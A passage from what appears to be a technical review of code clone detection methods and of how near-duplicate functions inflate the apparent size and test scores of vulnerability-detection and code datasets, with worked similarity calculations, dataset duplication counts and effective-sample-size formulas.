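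This gap is a problem because two ordinary functions in one C program can't share a name, so people who copy a function within a program usually have to rename it. SourcererCC would easily link the copy to the original, since it gives more weight to tokens that occur often and the function's name occurs only once.

Changing `<` to `<=` in the loop can make it run one step too far, so that the function writes the closing `'\0'` just past the end of the destination. This is a classic security flaw, but both similarities are exactly 1 because neither method looks at operators. Both similarities are also 1 when a fix moves a size check from after a copy to before it, because the two versions contain the same tokens. Only the same-label rule keeps such pairs from counting as copies.

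The recursive version shows why the multiset comparison is useful. It uses almost the same vocabulary as the loop, so its set similarity of 0.88 is above the threshold. But it never uses `i`, which occurs eight times in the original, and it uses `1` five times instead of once, so its multiset similarity is only 0.45.

On short functions, then, the rule is sensitive to names but ignores operators, keywords and order. It can link functions that behave differently and miss copies that differ in one word. Lowering the minimum to five tokens brings in many of these short functions. If a function has only five distinct tokens, renaming one in a copy reduces the set similarity to 4/6 = 0.67.

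### Chains of unlike functions

A long enough chain can join functions that share no tokens. Suppose a programmer copies a function with ten distinct tokens, each occurring once, and renames one token, then copies the copy and renames another, until all ten have changed. Each version has a similarity of 9/11 = 0.82 to the one before, so the tool links every neighboring pair and puts all eleven versions in one cluster.

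| Number of tokens renamed | Similarity to the first version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| 2 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| 5 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| 10 | 0/20 = 0 |

Keeping only the first version would remove ten functions, nine of which fall below the threshold when compared directly with the first. The last version shares no identifier or literal with the first. All eleven have the same structure, so someone might still want to treat them as copies. But the tool ignores structure and would form the same chain even if the programmer had also changed the operators and keywords along the way.

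Allamanis acknowledges that similarity isn't transitive but found that assuming it was didn't reduce accuracy on files. Function-level datasets offer more opportunities for chains because they can contain families of small functions that vary a little from one to the next, such as functions that read different settings of the same device.

Chains can also weaken the same-label rule. A repaired function may be similar to two vulnerable functions that aren't similar to each other. If the tool builds clusters before researchers compare labels, the two vulnerable functions will count as clones because they share a cluster and a label. Running the tool separately on the functions with each label avoids this.

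### How accurate are the detectors?

Allamanis personally checked 200 random pairs that the tool had marked as duplicates, 100 each from a JavaScript and a Java dataset, and judged every pair correct. With no errors in 200 pairs, the error rate is probably below about 1.5%. But both datasets consist of whole files, which Allamanis describes as a relatively easy case. The check also measured only precision, not recall, so it doesn't reveal how many real duplicates the tool missed.

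The best figures here for functions come from the original SourcererCC. Three clone experts examined 390 of the roughly two million pairs it had reported and accepted 355, a precision of 91%. The 35 errors included unrelated functions that used the same library in a similar way, and unit tests that checked different behavior through a similar series of statements. These pairs aren't clones for maintenance purposes, but in some of them, seeing one function in training could still help a model with the other.

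Sajnani and colleagues measured recall on BigCloneBench, a collection of about eight million manually checked pairs of Java functions. They included clones of at least six lines or 50 tokens. They compared SourcererCC with NiCad, a detector that can replace every identifier with the same placeholder before comparing code.

| Clone type | Pairs | Found by SourcererCC | Found by NiCad |
|---|---|---|---|
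| Type-1 | 35,787 | 100% | 100% |
| Type-2 | 4,573 | 98% | 100% |
| Type-3, at least 90% similar | 4,156 | 93% | 100% |
| Type-3, 70–90% similar | 14,997 | 61% | 95% |
| Type-3, 50–70% similar | 79,756 | 5% | 1% |
| Type-3 or Type-4, below 50% similar | 7,729,291 | 0% | 0% |

SourcererCC found 98% of the Type-2 clones even though it compares names as written, so most real Type-2 clones must keep many of their names. A complete renaming, as in `put_label`, seems to be rare. Among Type-3 clones that were 70 to 90% similar, SourcererCC found 86% within projects but only 48% between projects, a difference that Sajnani and colleagues attribute to renaming. It therefore misses more of the copies between projects, which are the ones that can still cross the split when researchers keep each project on one side.

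The length of the code also affects detection. In a separate test, the researchers made 112,500 artificial clones in Java, C and C#, each with a single edit, and SourcererCC found all of them. Every clone had at least 15 lines and 100 tokens, so a single edit could hardly bring the overlap below 0.7.

None of these figures applies directly to the function-level version of Allamanis's tool, which uses different tokens, a different measure and a much lower minimum length. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* examined 30 clusters from each dataset to learn why the copies existed, but it reports neither precision nor recall. It found groups of functions that were nearly identical in names and layout but did different things, such as one that starts a process and one that stops it. Precision and recall are probably lower on very short functions than in the SourcererCC tests.

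### Matching by hash

A simpler approach is to look only for exact matches. A hash function such as MD5 or SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short value. Identical texts always get the same value, and different texts almost never do, so a program can find every exact copy in one pass by storing the values and checking each new one against them.

A hash of unaltered source code is too sensitive for finding duplicates because a single extra space changes it. The C and C++ functions in the DiverseVul dataset were deduplicated this way, without first standardizing their layout. Ding and colleagues found that 3.3% of the vulnerable functions in the dataset's test set still had a copy in the training set, mainly because the copies differed in spacing.

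For PrimeVul, they therefore deleted all spaces, tabs and line breaks before computing the MD5 hash, and they report that no copies remain. This was guaranteed, because they checked for copies using essentially the same definition they had used to remove them. As they describe it, the procedure also leaves comments in place, so it would miss the Type-1 clone in the first section, which differs from the original by two comments. But it can't match a vulnerable function with its fixed version, because any change other than whitespace changes the hash.

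In *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, Russell, Kim and colleagues (2018) went much further, rewriting each C or C++ function in a vocabulary of only 156 tokens. They gave common types and library calls generic names and replaced all other identifiers with a single placeholder. They also replaced strings, characters and decimal numbers with placeholders, but kept keywords, operators and the digits of whole numbers. They removed any function whose rewritten form exactly matched another's.

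This rule would link `copy_name` and `put_label`, which differ only in names and one character literal. Because it keeps operators, it would separate `<` from `<=`. But it can't separate a flawed function from its fix when the fix only replaces one variable with another, because both variables become the same placeholder. For example, the flawed function might have a loop that stops at the length of the source when it should stop at the size of the destination.

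Russell and colleagues also removed functions that matched after compilation. For each function, they recorded the control-flow graph (a map of its blocks of instructions and the jumps between them), the operations in each block, and where the program sets and uses each variable. They treated two functions with the same record as duplicates even if their source code looked different. A `for` loop and an equivalent `while` loop can compile to the same instructions, so this step can catch some Type-3 and Type-4 clones. About a tenth of the 12.9 million functions remained after duplicate removal and other filtering. The researchers call this procedure extremely strict and accept the loss of data to get a cautious estimate of performance on new code.

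Few users of a finished dataset can repeat the compilation step. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) lists five datasets of real functions that can't be compiled because the code they depend on is missing. One is the dataset that Russell and colleagues published.

Researchers who work with compiled programs don't have this problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs*, trained a model to predict where a compiled program will jump when it computes the destination as it runs. They fingerprinted each function with a SHA-256 hash of its machine instruction names in order, leaving out registers, addresses and constants. They then removed test items whose function had the same fingerprint as one in the training set, which removed between 1.18% and 15.32% of the test items,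 depending on the kind of jump.

Compilation discards the names of local variables, so this fingerprint should match most Type-2 clones. It also matches a flawed function with its fixed version if the two differ only in a constant, such as the size of a buffer. It can match unrelated functions that are very short, since many of these consist of the same few instructions. The fingerprint can also miss a copy of the same source code compiled with different settings, because the compiler may choose other instructions.

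Exact matching can't handle added or removed statements, no matter what researchers standardize first. In *VulCoCo*, Bui, Tun and colleagues (2025) tested a hash that replaces variables, types and function calls with placeholders and removes whitespace and comments. Each vulnerable function in their test had five clones to find: one each of Type-1, Type-2 and Type-4, and two of Type-3. The top match was correct 98% of the time, but only 23% of the top five places held a correct clone, or little more than one per function.

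### Allowing a percentage of changes

NiCad can ignore renaming while limiting how much else may change. Tihanyi and colleagues used it on 331,000 C programs written by nine language models, and allowed up to 10% of the code to differ. NiCad reports Type-3 clones at two levels, both with this limit. Type 3-1 counts renamed variables as changes, while Type 3-2 ignores all renaming.

The number of clones found depends heavily on the level chosen. Among the 47,000 programs from the model Gemma-7B, NiCad found 657 Type-1 clones, 3,229 Type-2, 2,997 Type 3-1 and 10,199 Type 3-2. Type-2 includes the Type-1 clones, and Type 3-2 includes the Type 3-1 clones. Exact text matching would therefore have found about one in fifteen of the clones that the researchers removed from this group. Ignoring names and allowing small edits together found more than three times as many clones as either did alone.

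Tihanyi and colleagues kept the limit at 10% because a small change can decide whether a program is vulnerable, and because slightly different versions of a flaw may help a model learn to recognize it. Sajnani and colleagues had required only 70% similarity because they wanted to find as many clones as possible. The repaired `copy_name` adds two lines to the original's ten, so 2/12 = 17% of its lines are new. It would count as a clone of the flawed version under a 30% limit but not under a 10% limit.

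A percentage limit on changed lines is also stricter for short code. The programs that Tihanyi and colleagues studied had 86 lines on average, so a limit of 10% allowed about eight changed lines. In a function with fewer than ten lines, the same limit allows none, so NiCad finds only Type-1 and Type-2 clones.

NiCad is slow on large collections. In tests by Sajnani and colleagues, it needed almost 12 hours for ten million lines, compared with 32 minutes for SourcererCC, and it couldn't process 100 million lines. Most function-level vulnerability datasets are small enough for this not to matter, but the training data of language models is too large.

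### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

For very large collections, researchers often estimate Jaccard similarity instead of calculating it for every pair. MinHash does this by reducing each piece of code to a short list of numbers.

Take a hash function that gives every token an effectively random number. Apply it to all the tokens in a piece of code and keep only the smallest result. Now consider all the tokens that occur in either of two pieces of code. Each of these tokens is equally likely to have the smallest number of all. The two pieces have the same minimum exactly when that token occurs in both, which happens with probability

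(tokens in both) / (tokens in either) = J

where J is their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each piece of code a list of 100 numbers. The share of positions at which two lists agree is an estimate of J. Its standard error is √(J(1 − J)/100), or 0.04 when J is 0.8.

Comparing every pair of lists would still take too long. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by cutting each list into b bands of r numbers and putting two pieces of code in the same bucket if they agree on every number in at least one band. The probability of this is

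1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of five numbers, the probability rises steeply as the code becomes more similar.

| Jaccard similarity | Probability of sharing a bucket |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 |

The program then compares only pairs of pieces that share a bucket and rejects those that are dissimilar. It misses any similar pair that never shared a bucket.

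Mishra, Stallone and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Granite Code Models* to prepare training data for a family of IBM language models. They first removed exact copies with SHA-256. Then they grouped the remaining files into buckets with MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing, calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair in a bucket, and treated files as duplicates at a threshold of 0.7.

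MinHash speeds up the comparison but doesn't change what counts as similar. If the sets contain only identifiers and literals, it has the same weaknesses as Allamanis's tool. A better choice of items can remove some of them. Ouchebara and Dupont, for example, compared runs of five consecutive tokens, which preserve some of the token order. If the runs include operators and punctuation, `copy_name` has 57 distinct ones. Changing the function's name affects only two of these, for a similarity of 55/59 = 0.93, so a detector with a threshold of 0.8 now finds the renamed copy. Changing `<` to `<=` affects five, for a similarity of 52/62 = 0.84. This change now lowers the similarity, but the two versions still count as near-duplicates.

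Shorter functions are again more sensitive. Changing one token in the middle of a function typically replaces five runs with five new ones, so if the function has n distinct runs, its similarity to the original is (n − 5)/(n + 5). This is below 0.8 when n is less than 45.

### Embeddings

A language model can turn a function into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that functions with similar content have embeddings that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings doesn't require the functions to share exact words, so it can link renamed and rewritten code, including some Type-4 clones.

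Bui and colleagues used embeddings to find copies of known vulnerabilities. They made five clones each of 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 repaired versions, 1,000 clones in all. Simple scripts produced the Type-1 clones, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the others. With embeddings alone, 63% of the top five results were correct clones, compared with 23% for the hash. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to check each candidate raised this to 68%. The complete system found at least 52 of the 100 Type-4 clones of vulnerable functions.

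Small fixes are again the weakness. The system marked 15 clones of repaired functions as vulnerable, and in every case the flawed and repaired originals differed by only one or two lines. This would matter for deduplication only if researchers wanted to keep both versions, and they would then need labels or an exact comparison to separate them.

The threshold is also harder to interpret than a share of tokens or lines. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 improved the results on the artificial clones, and lowering it further to 0.6 changed nothing. On ten real projects, the researchers raised it to 0.85 to have fewer candidates to check, and 127 of the 225 functions the system reported (56%) were real vulnerable clones. They report 100% recall, but they compiled the list of real clones from the output of the tools they compared, so it leaves out any clone that every tool missed. They had also excluded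 the shortest 5% of their known vulnerable functions, partly because it is often unclear whether short functions are clones.

### The methods compared

The table gives the settings each group used. "Types caught" means the clone types a method can find in principle, and the last column includes cases where the method wrongly links different code.

| Method | Unit | Threshold | Types caught | Known misses and false links |
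|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourcererCC (Sajnani and colleagues) | Function | 70% of tokens shared | Type-1, most Type-2, closer Type-3 | Misses heavily renamed copies; ignores operators and order |
| Allamanis's tool | File of at least 20 tokens | Jaccard 0.8 for sets and 0.7 for multisets | Type-1, lightly changed Type-2 and Type-3 | Misses heavily renamed copies; ignores operators, keywords and order; forms chains |
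| The same tool in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* | Function of at least five tokens | As above, with the same label | As above | Also misses a single renaming in very short functions, and copies with opposite labels |
| MD5 without whitespace (Ding and colleagues) | Function | Exact match | Type-1 with unchanged comments | Misses any changed name, comment or statement |
| Renamed tokens or compiled features (Russell and colleagues) | Function | Exact match of either | Type-1, most Type-2, some Type-3 and Type-4 | Misses most added statements; links a flaw to a fix that only swaps variables |
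| Instruction names (Liu and colleagues) | Compiled function | Exact match | Type-1, most Type-2 | Misses copies compiled differently; links code that differs only in constants |
| NiCad (Tihanyi and colleagues) | Whole program | 10% difference | Type-1, Type-2, close Type-3 | Misses larger edits; slow on large collections |
| MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing (Mishra and colleagues) | File | Jaccard 0.7 | Type-1, lightly changed Type-2 and Type-3 | Misses heavily renamed copies and a few pairs that never share a bucket |
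| Embeddings (Bui and colleagues) | Function | Cosine 0.7, or 0.85 on real projects | Some of all four types | Links flaws to fixes of one or two lines |

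## How many distinct functions does a dataset hold, and where do the copies come from?

Public code contains many copies before anyone builds a dataset from it. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes and colleagues (2017) searched for identical files in 4.5 million projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They left out forks, which are copies of whole projects that GitHub records as copies. *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (2023), by Máj, one of the researchers, reprints the study with its counts for each language.

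| Language | Files | Distinct files | Surplus copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 million | 43.7 million | 40% |
| C and C++ | 61.6 million | 16.4 million | 73% |
| Python | 31.6 million | 9.2 million | 71% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 million | 15.6 million | 94% |
| All four | 427.8 million | 84.9 million | 80% |

According to the study's abstract, 70% of the files are copies, but only 85 million of the 428 million files are distinct, which makes the share 80%. The 70% is almost exactly the average of the percentages for the four languages, which weights them equally even though 61% of the files are JavaScript. A version of the abstract on the website of SPLASH 2017, the conference where the study was presented, gives 79%.

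Leaving out every file with fewer than 50 tokens changed the share of distinct files by at most about two percentage points, so tiny files don't explain the result, even though the most common file was an empty one. Choosing popular projects reduces duplication but still leaves many copies. In the 10,000 most popular projects, 9% of the Java files were exact copies, compared with 28% for Python, 41% for C and C++, and 44% for JavaScript.

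### From files to functions

Dataset publishers usually try to remove exact copies first. Allamanis examined ten datasets that had all gone through this step and still found near-duplicates in every one. The table gives each dataset's duplication factor d, which is its share of surplus copies.

| Dataset | Each entry is a | Entries | d | Average cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concode (Java) | function | 229,000 | 68.7% | 6.1 |
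| Python docstrings v2 | function | 195,000 | 31.5% | 3.5 |
| Java GitHub Corpus | file | 1,854,000 | 24.8% | 2.1 |
| JavaScript-150k | file | 112,000 | 20.7% | 3.7 |
| Python Autocomplete | function | 70,000 | 20.3% | 2.6 |
| Java-Large | file | 1,863,000 | 20.2% | 2.9 |
| C#-19 | file | 28,000 | 10.6% | 4.4 |
| Python docstrings v1 | function | 105,000 | 9.2% | 2.3 |
| Python-150k | file | 126,000 | 6.6% | 2.6 |
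| Java-Small | file | 80,000 | 4.7% | 2.6 |

The function-level datasets have an average d of 32%, compared with 15% for the others. There are only four of them, one at 9.2%, so this doesn't prove that function-level datasets generally have a higher d, but there is a good reason to expect it. Suppose two files hold ten functions each and have six in common. A detector that compares whole files wouldn't link them, because they share only six of 14 distinct functions. Splitting the files into functions gives 20 entries with six surplus copies, so d rises from 0 to 30%. Allamanis also suspects that the file-level datasets would look worse if each entry were a single function.

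### Counts for vulnerability datasets

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* reports a different measure, uniqueness, the share of entries that have no clone with the same label elsewhere in the dataset. Uniqueness was 0.899 for Devign, a dataset of hand-labeled C functions, 0.830 for Big-Vul, 0.163 for Juliet and 0.021 for D2A.

Between 10% and 98% of the entries in these datasets therefore had at least one copy. The paper's abstract gives the range as 17 to 99%, and later work, including *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), repeats it. The 17% is Big-Vul's figure, so the abstract's range excludes Devign, which falls below it. None of the four uniqueness values corresponds to 99%.

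*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) audited seven datasets that pair each vulnerable function with its repaired version. Ignoring spacing, it removed pairs that repeated another pair, pairs whose code was the same before and after the repair, and pairs whose vulnerable function matched the repaired function of a different pair.

| Dataset | Pairs at the start | Repeated pairs | Same code before and after | Conflicts with another pair | Pairs left |
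|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 188,635 | 161 | 177,842 | 351 | 10,281 |
| CleanVul | 42,063 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42,063 |
| CVEfixes | 41,829 | 22,582 | 1,518 | 494 | 17,235 |
| DiverseVul | 14,484 | 8 | 502 | 10 | 13,964 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 11,743 | 0 | 366 | 117 | 11,260 |
| PrimeVul | 4,704 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,704 |
| SafeCoder | 1,268 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 1,238 |
| All seven | 304,726 | 22,767 | 180,241 | 973 | 100,745 |

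Most of the 67% drop in the total comes from unchanged functions in Big-Vul, not from duplication. Big-Vul has about 10,900 vulnerable functions, and nearly all its other entries are functions that no repair touched, which serve as examples of safe code. Their before and after versions are therefore identical. Without Big-Vul, the total falls by 22%, and CVEfixes accounts for nearly all of that. The other five datasets together lost 1.4% of their pairs.

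These low figures reflect the strict definition of a copy. Only 0.08% of Big-Vul's pairs repeated another pair, although its uniqueness of 0.830 means 17% of its entries have a clone. The uniqueness figure treats Type-3 clones as copies, so most of the copies in Big-Vul probably differ by more than spacing.

The seven datasets also overlap. Of the vulnerabilities in PrimeVul, 69.8% are also in DiverseVul, so adding PrimeVul's 4,704 pairs to DiverseVul would contribute only about 1,400 new ones. VulnPatchPairs barely overlaps with the other six. Overlap matters to anyone who merges datasets, or who trains a model on one and treats another as an independent test.

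Later counts confirm that exact matching misses some copies. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) combined the 35,849 entries labeled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. After removing comments and standardizing spacing, it counted 25,807 distinct functions, 28% fewer. Of these, 2,707 (10.5%) were also labeled "not vulnerable" somewhere. Most of these conflicts (2,210) were between datasets, so checking each dataset separately would miss them.

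After Ouchebara and Dupont removed exact copies from VulSpot, 283,361 C and C++ functions remained, of which 46,708 fell into 20,864 clusters of near-duplicates. This gives a u of 0.835 and a d of 9.1%, but the clusters ignore labels, so a vulnerable function and its repaired version can count as copies. Requiring copies to share a label would give a higher u.

### Why the copies exist

Many programmers copy outside libraries into their own projects. Lopes and colleagues found that 6% of the JavaScript projects contained a folder of libraries downloaded by npm, the usual tool for installing them, and that these folders held almost 70% of the JavaScript files. According to Máj, 89% of the remaining files were also copies. In Java and C++, the most widely copied libraries included Cordova and Boost. A dataset that draws functions from many projects will collect a copy of a library function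 from each project that includes it.

Forks have a similar effect, and some remain even after removing those that GitHub records. Máj and colleagues rechecked an earlier study of 729 projects and found 33 that shared commits with other projects. Eighteen of the 33, including litecoin and megacoin, were related to Bitcoin. Their developers had started new currencies from existing code, and each new project contained a copy of the old commit history.

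Successive versions of the same code are another common source of duplicates. Most of the near-duplicates Allamanis examined in JavaScript-150k were either different versions of one file or configuration files that differed mainly in their values. Exact copies were more common among Java-Large's duplicates, which also included old versions and routine code. In all the datasets, most duplicates shared a file name.

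Vulnerability datasets are especially likely to hold several versions of the same function because researchers collect a function each time someone repairs it. In VulSpot, about 9% of the repaired versions of C and C++ functions later needed another security fix. Each of these functions then enters the dataset again as vulnerable, perhaps with few other changes. The Linux kernel adds more versions because its developers apply each fix to several older releases still in use. The public vulnerability database lists these adapted fixes, called backports, alongside the original, so Ouchebara and Dupont had to detect them and drop those that repeated a fix to the main version.

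Some functions, such as the start and stop functions mentioned earlier, resemble each other because they do related jobs. This can happen without anyone copying code. Programmers also copy a function and rename it to suit a new purpose, which creates a family of similar functions within one project.

Code generators also produce copies. Lopes and colleagues inspected a small random sample of near-duplicate files and traced most of them to such tools, such as the command that creates the starting files for a website in Django, a Python framework. C++ was an exception, with generated code in only 15% of the sample. Juliet, an extreme case among vulnerability datasets, consists of test programs generated from templates. The same function therefore recurs with small variations, which explains most of the dataset's low uniqueness.

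Language models have become another source of copies. *LLMVul* (2026) presents a dataset of C and C++ functions that language models wrote and programmers included in real projects. Removing 7,632 duplicates (26.3% of the functions collected) left 21,430 functions. The duplicates arose when the same AI suggestion appeared in several commits or forks. Exact matching would miss suggestions that programmers edited, so near-duplicates may be even more common.

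Some copies come from how researchers build a dataset. The automatic checker that labeled D2A reports each possible flaw at a particular line, and each report becomes an entry containing the whole function. A function with many reported lines therefore enters the dataset many times, which explains why 94% of D2A's clones are Type-1. *A Function-level Dataset of Vulnerable and Fixed Source Code* (2026) describes a similar problem, on a smaller scale, in a dataset of JavaScript and TypeScript code. A check of 97 pairs of commits flagged as duplicates found 87 in which different sources had listed the same issue under different commit identifiers, and these were merged.

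The cause of the copies matters because only some of them also occur in practice. A tool that scans whole projects will often find copied libraries, but it will never find 50 copies of a function that were created because a checker reported 50 of its lines.

### From uniqueness to a dataset's real size

A dataset's distinct functions include every function without a clone, plus one function from each clone cluster. Uniqueness (u) measures only the share without clones, so if u is 0.021, more than 2.1% of the dataset is distinct. How much more depends on the number of clusters.

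Suppose a dataset has N entries. The unique ones contribute uN distinct functions. The other (1 − u)N entries lie in clusters of at least two. If they all belong to one enormous cluster, they add a single function, so the total is barely more than uN. If they all form pairs, they add half their number:

uN + (1 − u)N/2 = N(1 + u)/2

The number of distinct functions therefore lies between uN and N(1 + u)/2. D2A has 1,295,623 entries and a u of 0.021, so it could hold anywhere from 27,000 to 661,000 distinct functions, a range too wide to be much use. The range is narrow when u is high. For Devign, it is 90% to 95% of the entries.

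The average cluster size gives the missing information. If the clusters contain m entries on average, the number of distinct functions is

uN + (1 − u)N/m

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* reports an average of 57 duplicates in D2A. If this means 57 surplus copies per cluster, the average cluster has 58 entries, and the 1,268,000 entries that aren't unique form about 22,000 clusters. Adding the 27,000 unique entries would give about 49,000 distinct functions, or 4% of D2A's stated size.

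That reading of the 57 is an inference. The figure could instead be the average number of copies per entry. Large clusters would then count more heavily because they contain more entries, and the ordinary average cluster size would be smaller than 58. That would make 49,000 roughly the minimum.

The researchers examined 30 clusters from each dataset by hand, which allows a rough check. The 30 from D2A contained 2,288 functions, an average of 76 per cluster. If these clusters are typical, D2A has about 44,000 distinct functions, close to the other estimate. The table shows the results of the same method for all four datasets.

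| Dataset | u | Distinct share, from u alone | Average size of the 30 clusters | Estimated distinct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 0.899 | 90–95% | about 2.5 | 94% |
| Big-Vul | 0.830 | 83–92% | about 2.5 | 90% |
| Juliet | 0.163 | 16–58% | 7 | 28% |
| D2A | 0.021 | 2–51% | 76 | 3% |

Thirty clusters are enough for Devign and Big-Vul, where the estimate hardly depends on cluster size, but a weak basis for D2A, where one very large cluster can greatly change the average. The estimates also count a function twice if it appears under both labels, because the same-label rule puts the two groups of copies in separate clusters.

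When a dataset's makers report d, the share of distinct functions is just 1 − d. Concode has a d of 68.7%, so 31.3% of its functions, or about 72,000, are distinct.

*ManyTypes4Py* (Mir, Latoškinas and Gousios, 2021) gives both kinds of figure for a collection of Python files. Clone clusters contained 78.4% of the files, so u was 0.216 if labels are ignored, while d was 69.5%, so 30.5% of the files were distinct. From u alone, one could tell only that the distinct share was between 22% and 61%.

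The average in the formula has to be the mean, because a few large clusters hold many of the copies. Their clusters had a mean of 8.73 files and a median of three, and using the median gives a distinct share of 48% instead of the true 30.5%. Allamanis's ten datasets have the same skew. In nine of them, the median cluster size is two and the mean is as high as 4.4.

The two measures also limit each other. If there are any copies, u is below 1 − d, and it is at least 1 − 2d because every cluster has at least one surplus copy. *LLMVul* had a d of 0.263 before cleaning, so between 47% and 74% of the functions collected were unique. On GitHub, 80% of files were surplus copies, but more than 80% had a copy somewhere, because the file that would be kept from each cluster also has copies.

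The formula for u also applies to the near-duplicates on GitHub. Lopes and colleagues first merged files that differed only in layout, comments or the order of their tokens, which left 77.4 million. They then ran SourcererCC with a threshold of 80% and found no near-duplicate for 44.5 million of these. The other 32.9 million formed at most 16.4 million clusters, so between 44.5 and 61 million files were distinct by this standard, or 10 to 14% of the original 428 million.

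### Uniqueness depends on the size of the dataset

A random sample from a dataset has higher uniqueness than the full dataset, because sampling can keep an entry and drop its copies. If sampling keeps each entry with probability s, an entry from a cluster of size c loses all its copies with probability (1 − s)^(c − 1), by the same reasoning as for a random split.

In a dataset made up entirely of pairs, u is 0. In a 10% sample of it, u is about 0.9, because each sampled entry's partner is missing nine times out of ten. Sampling raises u substantially even when clusters are big. If every cluster in D2A had 58 entries, a 1% sample would still contain about 13,000 functions, but its u would be about 0.57 instead of 0.021.

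Comparing the uniqueness of a small dataset with that of a large one can therefore be misleading, since the smaller one may look cleaner only because it includes fewer of the existing copies. Allamanis cites the ten datasets' smaller size and their makers' efforts to clean them as reasons they had fewer duplicates than Lopes and colleagues found on GitHub.

The 1% sample of D2A would contain 13,000 fairly varied functions, but further samples from D2A would soon repeat the same functions.

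### How much evidence a test set provides

The number of distinct functions matters most for a test set, because it affects how precise a score is. Near-duplicates complicate the count. A model may be right about one and wrong about another, so a second near-duplicate adds a little evidence. Statisticians describe the total evidence as the effective sample size, the number of independent test items that would give an equally precise score.

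Count each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If n answers are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. Now suppose the answers come in clusters of m and that any two answers in the same cluster have a correlation of r. Each answer varies together with m − 1 others, which raises the variance of the average to

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The effective sample size is therefore

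n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 1,000 test entries in clusters of five and a correlation of 0.9 within clusters, the effective sample size is 1,000/4.6, or about 217. If a model scores 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 independent entries. A lead of 4 or 5 points over a fixed target could therefore easily be due to chance.

| Correlation r | Effective sample size (1,000 entries in clusters of five) |
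|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 217 |
| 1 | 200 |

At a correlation of 1, the model gets either every entry in a cluster right or every entry wrong, and if the clusters are equal in size, the effective sample size is the number of clusters. The earlier example of a ten-entry test set worth 3.3 functions also assumed a correlation of 1, but its clusters differed in size. When sizes differ, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, which is the average size of the cluster that a random entry belongs to.

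Unequal cluster sizes can reduce the effective sample size far more than d suggests. Take two test sets of 1,000 entries, each with 200 distinct functions (d = 0.8). The first has 200 clusters of five and an effective sample size of 217, as above. The second has 199 functions that occur once and one that occurs 801 times. A random entry in the second set belongs, on average, to a cluster of 642, so at the same correlation the effective sample size is less than two. The score depends almost entirely on whether the model gets the repeated function right. Keeping one entry from each cluster would raise the second set's effective sample size to 200.

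The correlation depends on the model as well as the code, so researchers can't calculate it from the dataset alone. They can estimate it from a model's answers, or avoid needing it by averaging the answers within each cluster and calculating the margin of error from those averages. Both methods account only for copies within the test set, not for duplicates across sets.

The formula also assumes that clusters are independent. Functions from the same project often share a programming style and kinds of mistake, so a model's answers on them may be correlated even when no two functions are copies. The effective sample size is then smaller than the formula gives.

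### What the counts miss

A dataset can have many distinct functions and still have poor labels. Devign has the highest uniqueness of the four datasets above, but Zhang and Chen report that when Risse and colleagues checked 100 Devign functions labeled vulnerable, only 47 were vulnerable.

Zhang and Chen's own audit accounts for both problems. They had AI agents rebuild old versions of programs and try to trigger the flaw in each of the 35,849 entries labeled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The agents confirmed 57% of the labels, corrected 19%, and could not settle most of the rest. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample without seeing the agents' decisions and agreed with at least 90% of the confirmations. Resolving conflicting labels and removing exact copies left 15,890 confirmed vulnerable functions, 44% of the original number. That share is probably too low because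 some of the undecided entries may be real vulnerabilities, but the 15,890 functions still include near-duplicates.

The number of distinct functions is also a poor measure of variety. VulSpot has about 257,500 distinct C and C++ functions by its own definition of a near-duplicate, but 75% of the vulnerable functions come from the Linux kernel. A model could do well on these by learning the habits of one group of programmers.

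The kinds of flaw are distributed just as unevenly. Li and colleagues grouped the entries in their datasets by the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of software flaws. The five to ten most common kinds typically made up 55 to 80% of a dataset. Among 25 of the most dangerous kinds in the merged datasets, the most common had 166 times as many entries as the rarest. Removing copies wouldn't correct this, since many different functions can have the same kind of flaw.

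Finally, both u and d treat a near-duplicate as adding nothing, although a small difference can be very useful. In VulSpot, a typical security fix changes two statements, or about 8% of the function. A model trained on the function before and after the fix may learn which statements made it vulnerable, whereas two unrelated functions differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

Such pairs are useful in testing for the same reason. A model that can't detect the fix will give both versions the same answer and be right about exactly one of them. Its accuracy on any set of such pairs is therefore 50%, with no sampling error. Whether it is right about one version has a correlation of −1 with whether it is right about the other, while results on ordinary copies are positively correlated.

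## How far do scores fall when the copies are removed?

The most direct way to measure the effect of copies is to train a model and score it on a test set that includes cross-set duplicates, then on the same set without them. Because the model is the same, any difference in score comes from the test items.

### Code completion and naming

In 2018, Allamanis measured this drop for several tasks. Most tasks used a random split, with 50% of the files for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing. The training set kept all its copies. Both versions of the test set had only one file from each clone cluster, so duplicates within the test set did not affect the scores.

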